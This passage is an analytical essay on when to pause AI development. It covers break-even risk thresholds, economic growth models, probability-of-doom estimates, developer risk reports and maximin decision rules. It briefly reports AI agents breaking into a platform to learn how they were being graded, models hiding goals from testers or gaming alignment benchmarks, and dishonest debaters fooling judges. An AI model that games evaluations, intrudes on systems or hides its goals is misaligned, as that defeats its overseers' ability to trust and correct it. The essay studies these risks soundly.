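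If research reduces the risk at a constant rate *r*, and other catastrophes have a yearly probability *h*, this rule means deploying when the risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*). The formula is almost the same as Bostrom's, with the yearly chance that civilisation ends in place of the yearly chance that a person dies. If *h* is 0.1 percent, humanity should deploy at a risk of about 9 percent when research removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, and at just under 1 percent when it removes 10 percent. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

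Binder also points out that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept higher risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger. A technique that cut the risk from 40 to 15 percent could persuade a selfish developer to launch who would otherwise have waited for a much safer system.

### When the benefit is income

The economist Charles Jones studies a different benefit, faster economic growth. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones's 2024 paper on growth and existential risk has a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra dollar adds less to well-being as people grow richer.

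A simplified version shows why. Suppose AI raises income by a proportion *g* each year and has a yearly probability *d* of killing everyone, and judge each plan only by the income people have when the AI stops. Let *v* be the value of a year of life divided by a year's income. Running the AI for another year adds *g* times current income but risks, with probability *d*, lives worth *v* times that income. The planner should therefore continue as long as

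*g*/*d* > *v*.

*v* rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. How quickly it rises depends on the curvature of the utility function. Every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being under logarithmic utility, while with a curvature of 2 every doubling adds half as much as the last, so total well-being has an upper limit. The table assumes that a year of life is now worth six times a year's income and that the yearly risk is 1 percent.

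| Growth with AI | Utility | Years to run the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10% a year | Logarithmic | 40 | 33% |
| 10% a year | Curvature of 2 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 30% a year | Logarithmic | 80 | 55% |
| 30% a year | Curvature of 2 | 5 | 5% |

If growth is 30 percent and the yearly risk is 1 percent, the planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth 30 times a year's income. With logarithmic utility that takes 80 years, over which extinction is more likely than not. With a curvature of 2 it takes five years, and tripling the growth rate hardly changes the acceptable risk. A 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post by Houlden summarises Jones's model for non-economists and explores extensions that add economic growth without AI, so that stopping gives up less, and safety progress from pausing or from investment, which makes stopping more useful.

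A curvature of 2 also limits the risk worth taking for any amount of wealth. On the assumptions in the table, infinite income would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get it. (The match with the threshold in the standing table is a coincidence.) The limit is much higher if AI also lengthens life, because someone who already has plenty of money gains little from more of it but may still gain a great deal from another lifetime. If AI doubled life expectancy as well as making everyone infinitely rich, the value would rise from 6 to 14 and the acceptable risk to 57 percent. Bostrom also reports that medical gains greatly increase the risk that Jones's planner can tolerate.

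In 2025 Jones considered how much spending a 1 percent risk would justify. US agencies have valued a statistical life at $9 million. At that value, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $90,000 per person, roughly a year's economic output per head in the United States. A risk can therefore be small enough to accept and still be well worth reducing. The calculation gives no weight to future generations, but it assumes that the money removes the whole risk. A programme that removed only a tenth of the risk would justify a tenth of the spending.

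### Which assumptions drive the gap

The table below shows how much each assumption matters if the risk today is 20 percent and research removes 10 percent of it each year. The first four rows come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the sixth from a commenter's test of the paper's model, and the others follow from the formulas above.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---:|---:|
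| Existing people only, no discounting | 8 months | 19% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 15% |
| Discounting, and life after launch twice as good | none | 20% |
| The same, with diminishing value of extra life | 1.1 years | 18% |
| No discounting, and a life expectancy of 60 years after launch | 10.8 years | 6% |
| Existing people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations | 11 years | 6% |
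| All future generations, with a 0.1% yearly risk of other catastrophes | 29 years | 1% |

The largest difference comes from whose welfare counts, and even a partial commitment to the impersonal standpoint changes the answer considerably. The commenter supposed that people would accept a 10 percent shorter life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come after them. They would still expect about 1,000 more years, but they would wait 11 years before launch instead of 8 months, and the risk at launch would fall by two thirds. This is a serious problem for using Bostrom's figures as a guide to policy, since many people would probably make some sacrifice to prevent human extinction.

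Discounting, which gives less weight to later benefits, can favour either caution or an earlier launch. If superintelligence only makes life longer, most of the benefit lies centuries away, so discounting shrinks it and favours caution. At 3 percent a year, it lowers the threshold in the now-or-never model from 97 to 44 percent. If superintelligence makes life much better straight away, discounting makes people less willing to wait for the improvement. It also favours the earlier launch when comparing 2034 with 2100. At 3 percent a year, success in 2100 is worth only about 14 percent of success in 2034, which makes the 2034 launch better by a wide margin. The essay's conclusion holds only if the discount rate is close to zero.

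Curvature matters much more in Jones's model than in Bostrom's. Bostrom takes a curvature of 0.26 from studies of how people value years of life. Someone with that curvature would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, but it lowers the now-or-never threshold only from 97 to 93 percent. The studies cover ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether people would value their thousandth year the same way. If they valued it much less, the result would be closer to the fifth row of the table, where the benefit is only 20 more years of life.

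From either standpoint, there is no reason to wait unless waiting lowers the risk. People who care equally about future generations can therefore still disagree about a pause if they disagree about whether it would lower the risk.

The death rate during the wait is also uncertain. Bostrom says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years without AGI, it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most people now alive could expect to survive that long. One commenter objects that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models safety progress in great detail. Bostrom replies that progress on longevity has been slow so far and that early AI might speed it up, which would be another reason to put any pause as late as possible.

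### Objections to gambling with everyone's life

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes four criticisms of Bostrom's paper. It leaves out future generations, and it measures well-being instead of what people want. It doesn't address consent, although Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. Finally, he accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, promoting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from a particular moral standpoint.

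Bostrom answered much the same charges from another critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks the person-affecting standpoint may be one part of a more complex view, though not the whole truth, and is worth studying separately. He says people's concern for their children favours waiting, but they also care about their parents, which favours speed. On consent, he replies that a patient makes the final decision about surgery and can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. He concedes that people may well quote the paper carelessly.

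These replies answer the charge that Bostrom endorses everything the models imply, but they do less to answer the complaint about future generations. Concern for parents may cancel out concern for living children, but wanting humanity to continue is a separate wish, and even a modest version of it would lengthen the best wait from months to more than a decade. Bostrom accepts that an analysis of extinction risk should include this wish, but he has not yet done that analysis for the timing question.

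Another critic in the same discussion argues that, from this standpoint, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for a faint hope of immortality. Bostrom responds that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. For example, they spend far more on current services than on nuclear waste, and they leave debts to their successors. The critic agrees that governments give future people less weight, but points out that this is very different from giving them none. Almost any politician, the critic says, would regard human extinction as a catastrophe even if everyone now alive died happy.

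Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, the now-or-never model treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone as equivalent to certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous. The commenter who raised the objection adds that the gamble with everyone's lives is worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because the 3 percent who survive the certain killing could rebuild.

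Bostrom replies that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, and that his later models include some of what it leaves out. He also sees two moral differences between the deals. Selecting and killing people may be worse than allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. And the second deal leaves a few people with enormously long lives and everyone else dead, which matters to those who care about equality of outcomes as well as equality of chances.

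The commenter answers that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. With a starting risk of 50 percent and research removing 5 percent of it each year, the basic timing model puts the launch at a risk of 32 percent, which corresponds to killing about a third of humanity. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing a technology to proceed is also weaker here, because a developer that launches a system it believes has a 32 percent chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing it to proceed. A patient can accept a 32 percent risk of dying in surgery, but the developer would be accepting that risk for billions of people who had not agreed to it.

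## How well founded are the probabilities of a hard world?

A break-even threshold is useful only when there is an estimate of the danger to compare with it. Many AI researchers have published such estimates, usually as a "probability of doom". Most of these figures are not estimates of *p*, the probability of a hard world, and nobody has a reliable method for checking them.

### Converting a probability of doom

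The hard world is defined by what happens if AI development continues at its present pace, so whether catastrophe occurs also depends on whether people keep to that pace. A forecaster who expects governments to step in will therefore give a lower probability of doom than one who thinks the technology is equally dangerous but expects nobody to act.

Write *d* for the probability of doom and *q* for the probability that a pause takes place. Suppose that superintelligence arrives sooner or later, that catastrophe happens only in the hard world, and that a pause is equally likely in both worlds. People in the hard world then escape only if a pause takes place and works, which has probability *qs*. This gives

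*d* = *p*(1 − *qs*), so *p* = *d*/(1 − *qs*).

Suppose a forecaster puts doom at 10 percent, thinks a pause as likely as not, and accepts the standing table's rescue chance of 2/3. Then *qs* is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and *p* is 10 percent divided by (1 − 1/3), or 15 percent. A government that mistook the 10 percent for *p* would press on, because 10 percent is below the threshold of 1/7. But the forecaster's beliefs favour a pause, because 15 percent is above that threshold. The 10 percent is lower than *p* because it includes the chance that a pause prevents doom, so it can't be a reason not to pause.

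Under these assumptions, a probability of doom can only understate *p*. Without them, it can also overstate *p*, because some forecasters include catastrophes that people deliberately cause with AI, which could happen even if alignment is easy. The probability of doom also depends on the period it covers. Someone who gives a 20 percent chance of doom over the next 20 years, and a 50 percent chance that superintelligence arrives by then, is putting the risk at 40 percent if it does arrive.

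The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, implies that *p*, the probability of the hard world, is close to 1. It does not predict that anyone will build superintelligence. A year later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) were still recruiting people to their cause, which makes sense only if doom is avoidable.

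### The spread of estimates

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives one of the highest recent figures from a senior researcher. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. He says the figure is not precise and mainly reflects how many basic questions remain open. It also accounts for human conduct, since he thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. His *p* should therefore be higher than 50 percent. With the forecaster's values for *q* and *s*, it would be 75 percent.

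Other estimates are lower. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told a summit in October that AI had a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years. He added, "It depends on what we do next". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes a safety researcher leaving Anthropic who put the chance above 10 percent over the same period. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years. Hinton was disagreeing with Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, who is more optimistic.

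These figures cover different outcomes and periods, so averaging them would be meaningless. They are also a poor guide to what the whole field believes, because researchers who think the danger is high have more reason to resign over it or write about it in the press. A survey avoids some of that bias. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 14.4 percent. Those answers are now old, but if they are read as estimates of *p*, the choice of summary can matter a lot, because the median is well below the standing table's threshold of 14.3 percent and the mean is just above it.

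Irving's reasons show how much such a number depends on judgement. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he says that all the AI companies' evidence comes from models below superintelligence. He expects an abrupt change once systems pass human level, and he is less confident than many people at the companies that good behaviour will survive it. Part of his doubt comes from work on Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, but when they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote viciously racist poems.

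The interviewer objects that more capable models may generalise better. Irving agrees that they may, but says that a current Claude model recently mistook his question about a rental contract for a cyberattack. He also describes an OpenAI experiment in which people debated physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find its flaw. This is a problem for plans to have AI systems supervise one another by debating, and Irving says nobody has a good solution.

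Such cases are good reasons to doubt that present methods will keep working, but they don't show whether the risk is 20, 50 or 80 percent. Irving recalls having much the same disagreement about generalisation with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, in 2018 or 2019. Neither has persuaded the other, even though researchers have built many models since.

### What safety assessments add

Developers' safety assessments might seem a firmer basis for an estimate because they examine actual models in detail. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment among other dangers. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company now rates the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low".

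Most of the conclusions are in words instead of numbers, which makes them hard to combine. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It gives four lines of support: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and the results of alignment tests. Each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak lines of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion only if they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that hid its goals could mislead both its users and its testers. Anthropic's report lists undetected awareness of being tested among its limitations.

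METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment assessment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

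Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Their main reason for agreeing with Anthropic, limited capability, provides very little evidence about *p*. It makes a present model safe whether alignment is easy or hard, and it will stop doing so as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be very low but not negligible, partly because several weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. That record also provides very little evidence about *p*. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic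 risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

How far a reassuring assessment should lower *p* depends on how often such an assessment would miss the danger. Suppose a government starts with *p* at 20 percent, and an assessment that never raises a false alarm finds nothing wrong. If it would miss the problem in one hard world out of ten, Bayes' rule lowers *p* to

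(0.2 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4 percent,

and the government should press on. If it would miss the problem in eight hard worlds out of ten, *p* falls only to 17 percent, and the government should still pause.

Nobody knows the real miss rate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the models to game them. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months, while the forecasts by Turner and Hinton cover 10 and 20 years.

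### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable record of past cases and no tested theory, so their estimates are personal judgements.

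New events don't necessarily bring those judgements closer together. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the AI safety community has largely treated this and similar incidents as a crisis for alignment. Their view lies between that community's and the cybersecurity community's. Someone who blames the incident on weak security has less reason to raise *p* than someone who sees it as an early case of the fault that would make superintelligence dangerous.

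Dominitz and Manski call a strong belief with no credible foundation "incredible certitude". When people hold conflicting beliefs of this kind, the result is "dueling certitudes". Both often arise when people try to get an exact answer from evidence that supports only a range. Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility holds that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it become stronger.

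In an election poll from May 2024, for example, fewer than 1.4 percent of the people sampled responded, and 54.4 percent of those who did preferred Donald Trump. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent. To report 54.4 percent, a pollster must assume that they had the same preferences as those who did. Under the weaker assumption that the two groups differed by at most 5 points, his support was between about 49 and 59 percent, which still does not show whether he had a majority.

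Sunstein asks what could justify putting the chance of horrific harm from AI at 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. Frequentists derive probabilities from observed frequencies, and there are none to use here. Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them with evidence, but Sunstein doubts that they have any basis for an answer either.

People who start with different probabilities of a hard world will end up agreeing after enough shared evidence only if that evidence is more likely in one world than in the other. If easy and hard worlds would produce the same test results until superintelligence exists, people who start at 5 percent and 50 percent will stay there however many tests they see. Bayesians often reply that the starting probability matters little because shared evidence eventually produces agreement, but that reply fails in this case.

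The principle of insufficient reason treats every state as equally likely. Sunstein considers it arbitrary, and the alignment problem shows why, since *p* changes with how we divide the states even when our knowledge of alignment stays the same. With two states, easy and hard, *p* is 50 percent. If we split the hard world according to whether a pause would work, there are three states and *p* rises to 67 percent. If we instead split the easy world into seven varieties, *p* falls to 12.5 percent, and pressing on becomes the better choice.

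### Whether every choice implies a probability

Friedman and Savage would reply that a government can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Under the standing payoffs, pressing on implies a *p* below 1/7, and pausing implies a *p* above 1/7. If decision makers will rely on a probability anyway, it seems better to state it so that others can criticise it.

Sunstein answers that a revealed belief may be baseless, and he gives two examples. An observer could infer subjective probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs may still face real uncertainty. He also imagines an urn holding 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions. A player wins $1,000 for drawing a blue ball and loses $1,000 for drawing a green one. Agreeing to play shows a willingness to bet but provides no information about what is in the urn.

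This seems right. Implied probabilities also can't help a person choose, because we can infer them only after that person has chosen. They are very imprecise too, since pressing on fits a *p* of 1 percent as well as it fits 14 percent. They are more useful for finding inconsistencies. A minister who puts *p* at 30 percent and still presses on must think that delay loses more than the standing table assumes, or that a pause is less likely to work. Critics can then ask the minister to defend those assumptions.

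### Deciding with a range

People who reject exact probabilities can still defend a range. Sunstein thinks regulators can often give one, such as a more than 2 percent but less than 30 percent chance of catastrophe from a pandemic or climate change. Dominitz and Manski recommend starting with the weakest assumptions and strengthening them step by step to see what each adds. They also warn against ignoring credible information and treating almost anything as possible, which is the opposite mistake to incredible certitude.

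Their treatment of missing survey answers can be adapted to alignment. Suppose we are 80 percent confident that evidence from present models carries over to superintelligence, and that *p* is 5 percent if it does. Suppose also that we know nothing about the remaining 20 percent of cases. At best, alignment is easy in all of them, and *p* is 0.8 × 5 = 4 percent. At worst, it is hard in all of them, and *p* is 4 + 20 = 24 percent. To bring the top of the range below 1/7, we would need to be slightly more than 90 percent confident that the evidence carries over. That confidence is itself a judgement, and anyone who relies on the good behaviour of present models has to defend it.

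A probability range that lies wholly on one side of *p*\* is enough to make the decision, but a range of 4 to 24 percent contains 1/7, so the decision needs a further rule.

One such rule is to choose the act whose lowest expected value over the range is highest. In the standing table, both acts' expected values fall as *p* rises, so each is lowest at the upper end of the range, *u*. These lowest values are 100(1 − *u*) for pressing on and 90 − 30*u* for pausing. Under this rule, pausing is better whenever *u* exceeds 1/7.

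| Range for *p* | Lowest value of pressing on | Lowest value of pausing | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 to 10% | 90 | 87 | Press on |
| 1 to 20% | 80 | 84 | Pause |
| 4 to 24% | 76 | 82.8 | Pause |

The rule is less extreme than maximin because it still uses probabilities, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever supplies the highest estimate. A committee whose members all put *p* between 1 and 10 percent would continue. If a new member put it at 20 percent, the committee would have to pause, no matter how many others disagreed. The members therefore need a standard for which estimates are credible enough to include, and the rule does not supply one.

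A less cautious committee could also give some weight to the most favourable end of the range. If it weighted both ends of the range from 1 to 20 percent equally, it would be using the midpoint, 10.5 percent, and would continue. It would pause only if it gave the upper end more than about 70 percent of the weight. If the members were willing to say how likely each figure in the range was, they would not need a special rule, because only the average matters for expected value. For example, equally likely values of 5, 10 and 30 percent average 15 percent, which is just enough to justify a pause.

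Caution about *p* favours a pause only if the committee is more confident about the rescue chance, *s*, than about *p*. Suppose *p* is between 1 and 20 percent and *s* is between one third and two thirds. The expected value of a pause is lowest when *p* is 20 percent and *s* is one third. A pause is then worth only 30 in the hard world, and its expected value is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78, against 80 for pressing on. The rule that favoured a pause when *s* was known to be two thirds now favours pressing on, even though the range for *p* has not changed.

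## Maximin: choosing by the worst case

Someone who can't give even a range for *p* can still use maximin, which means choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad. In the standing table, the lowest payoff is 0 for pressing on and 60 for pausing, so pausing is the maximin choice.

This recommendation hardly depends on how much value the delay loses. If delay lost 90 points instead of 10, delayed success would be worth 10, and a pause would yield about 7 in the hard world, still more than 0. Someone who maximised expected value with those payoffs would pause only if the hard world were more than 93 percent likely. With the standing payoffs, maximin in effect treats the hard world as certain, so losses in the easy world don't affect the choice.

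The rule comes from the mathematician Abraham Wald, who introduced the principle of minimising the maximum risk in 1939 as a way for statisticians to choose estimates and tests (*Abraham Wald*, International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences, 2008). In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949), Wald derived such solutions from the theory of zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The decision maker picks an act, and an imaginary opponent called Nature answers with the state that is worst for that act.

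Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, reports that Wald's only stated reason for the rule was that it is reasonable to minimise the maximum risk when uncertainty is severe. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow compared an act that pays 100 in one state and 0 in another, like pressing on, with an act that pays 1 in both. Maximin picks the second act. Arrow objected that an opponent in a game wants to reduce our gains but Nature has no such motive, so it seems unreasonable to give up a possible 100 for the sake of 1.

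In 1951 Leonard Savage called maximin the only rule of comparable generality since Bayes's, published in 1763, but by 1961 he considered it an acknowledged failure that had done little good even as a rule of thumb. Engineers and operations researchers still use it widely to find designs that hold up when conditions vary. Sniedovich concludes that anyone who uses maximin must justify it, either for the case at hand or from more basic axioms.

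### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The best-known argument for using maximin in particular cases comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it, and argued that they should use maximin. He thought the rule plausible when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options, but he did not recommend it for choices in general. The case for maximin is strongest when all three conditions hold fully.

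In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a precautionary principle, a rule for acting against a possible harm before there is proof of it. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If we know nothing about the probabilities, it seems foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50. Gardiner's principle recommends avoiding the worst case whenever Rawls's conditions hold.

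Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, because otherwise anyone could block a policy by inventing a disaster it might cause. He thinks climate change qualifies, because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy can manage the cost of stabilising emissions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he sees the dispute over climate policy as being about whether the conditions hold, not about the principle. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges his claim that the principle matches our intuitions about such cases, and argues that a few practices from navigation match them better.

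### Whether AI meets the conditions

The legal scholar Matthew Tokson thinks AI is a prime candidate for maximin. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable for policy. He would break the risk into three parts: someone builds AI more capable than people, it is misaligned, and it drives us extinct. Each part has precedents, such as machines that beat people at chess and Go, AI systems that have misbehaved, and species wiped out by humans or invasive animals. Multiplying the estimates for the parts gives a rough probability of extinction.

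This defence makes it harder to meet Rawls's requirement that there be no reliable probabilities. The better Tokson's method works, the less reason there is to use maximin, since we could compare expected values instead. His position is consistent if the estimates are good enough to show that the threat is real but too rough to weigh against the benefits of AI. Much of the evidence on alignment fits this description, but the estimates of a government confident that *p* was below 10 percent would not.

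The case of AI meets Gardiner's demand for realism more easily. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Resnik's tests of plausibility, which include coherence, explanatory power, analogy and precedent. The hard world does reasonably well on these, because researchers can explain how a system could acquire the wrong goal while behaving well in training, and they have produced small examples, such as the agent that went to where the coin used to be.

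One can hardly accept extinction, so pressing on has the kind of worst case that Rawls had in mind. But maximin must also secure an acceptable minimum, and it is doubtful that a pause would. Gardiner's chooser can take the option with $50 and be sure of not being shot, but a government that pauses in the hard world still faces a one-in-three chance of extinction. The 60 in the standing table is an average that includes this chance.

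The most doubtful condition is that we care little about the gains we give up. If aligned superintelligence would prevent most deaths, a year's delay in the easy world could cost tens of millions of lives, and people who expected to die as a result would not consider that a small loss. For someone who cares equally about all future generations, the loss may be a tiny share of what is at stake, so the condition comes closer to holding. But the break-even probability is then also very low, so expected value usually favours a pause already, and maximin isn't needed to justify one.

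The economist Jonathan Aldred has offered another reading of the condition, which allows the gains to be large provided that no amount of them could make up for the worst outcome. A cure for ageing might be enormously valuable and still not justify a risk of extinction. Someone who believes this has to reject the standing table, which treats the delay as exactly as bad as a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. They also need another way to judge a pause that may fail, because it too carries a risk that no gain could justify.

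Past applications are a reason for caution. Gardiner thought the conditions held for genetically modified crops, and Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date.

### Sunstein's objections

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein examines several objections to maximin and rejects the claim that true uncertainty doesn't exist. He considers the weakest objection to be that the argument for maximin is trivial. If a society can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for $1, it obviously should, and no special principle is needed to justify this. Disputes arise over precautions with serious downsides. Steep cuts in greenhouse gases could raise energy prices and cause unemployment and poverty, eliminating the worst pandemics might require people to stay at home indefinitely, and eliminating the worst cases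 for AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

Maximin can still be useful when a precaution sacrifices little. Suppose delay loses 1 point and the rescue chance is two thirds, so a pause has the higher expected value if *p* is above 1.5 percent. Someone who has no idea whether *p* is above that figure can't decide by expected value, but under maximin they would pause. Whether to use maximin when the precaution sacrifices a lot is a harder question. Anyone who would use it then has to give up Rawls's condition about gains and find another defence of the rule.

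Economists made a different objection to Rawls in the 1970s, that only someone with infinite risk aversion would use maximin. If the hard world has probability *p*, a pause is worth having only if it saves more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much in the hard world as it loses in the easy one. That ratio is 99 when *p* is 1 percent and almost a million when *p* is one in a million. Someone who would pause however small *p* was, as maximin recommends, must therefore weigh the saving infinitely more heavily than the loss.

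Sunstein replies that this argument assumes the chooser knows *p*, and maximin is for people who don't. Refusing to guess a probability is different from knowing that it is one in a million and ignoring it. He accepts that the objection has some force when uncertainty is bounded. If we know only that the probability of a terrible outcome is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, strict maximin still requires us to eliminate that risk, although the whole range is low.

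*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two attitudes that could support a focus on bad outcomes. Ambiguity aversion means deciding as if the probabilities were unfavourable when we can't state them precisely, while risk avoidance means giving extra weight to worse outcomes. Sunstein's reply relies on ambiguity, so it weakens as evidence about alignment improves. A person who avoids risk could still favour a pause at some probabilities below 1/7, but would need infinite risk aversion to favour it at all of them.

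The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can give ranges of probabilities, and can sometimes say how likely different probabilities are. He answers that exotic cases do arise and that we are living with some of them. For AI, a rough range would often be enough to make maximin the wrong rule. With the standing payoffs, a committee that put *p* between 1 and 10 percent would have to ignore that range to follow maximin and pause.

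### Many hazards and one budget

Maximin becomes very expensive when there are many hazards. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes to which it can't assign probabilities. It also faces an equal number of lesser hazards, ranging from bad to extremely bad, with known probabilities between 1 and 90 percent. The society can eliminate any hazard, but at a high price. If it applies maximin to each possible catastrophe in turn, it could become poor and have nothing left to prevent an extremely bad event that is 90 percent likely.

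AI is one of several such hazards, along with engineered pandemics and nuclear war. A government that would pause AI development at any cost because of AI's worst case needs a reason not to spend without limit on preventing the others. It could compare each precaution's cost with the harm it might prevent, but that comparison isn't part of maximin.

Sunstein finds a more attractive approach in experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people to choose rules for distributing goods. Most participants preferred to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum, and rejected both maximising the average alone and helping the worst off above all else. In the standing table, a minimum of 50 would rule out pressing on. But if the rescue chance were one third instead of two thirds, a pause would bring only 30 in the hard world, and neither act would reach the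 minimum.

### When Sunstein would use maximin

Sunstein thinks that regulators who can't assign probabilities should ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. In his example, one option could bring 10 or −5 and another could bring 15 or −6. Maximin picks the first, which is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if that difference is unimportant and 15 is much better than 10. A regulator might likewise allow a technology that could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, although the maximin choice would be a ban.

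He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one act has a far worse worst case, the possible gains from the acts are not hugely different, and using the rule does not cause extremely large losses. For catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, he considers strong protective measures reasonable if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that this may lead to too many precautions. He also warns regulators to consider the best cases, since a new technology may bring enormous benefits.

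The standing table fits this description fairly well, because pausing is 60 points better in the hard world and only 10 worse in the easy one. If delay lost 50 points, delayed success would be worth 50 and a pause would bring about 33 in the hard world. The pause would then save less than it might lose, so Sunstein's test would no longer clearly favour it, although maximin still would. His test also needs more information than maximin does, because we have to know roughly how far apart the outcomes are to judge whether a loss is large compared with a saving.

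### Splitting the hard world

Someone who can't estimate the rescue chance has to list the soluble and insoluble hard worlds separately, as in this table.

| | Easy world | Hard, but a pause solves it | Hard, and nothing solves it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pressing on | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Pausing | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The worst payoff is now 0 for both acts, so maximin can't choose between them, even though nothing about the world or the acts has changed. This is awkward for supporters of maximin, because the rule recommends a pause only to people who know enough to estimate the rescue chance. Wald intended the rule for people who can't assign any probabilities, and for them it produces a tie.

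Dominitz and Manski make the general point that the chosen act can vary markedly with the set of states, even if the payoffs and the decision rule stay the same. They recommend a realistic set, but that doesn't remove the tie, because Anthropic's most pessimistic scenario, in which nobody can control a system more capable than humanity, belongs in any realistic set unless someone can show that it is false.

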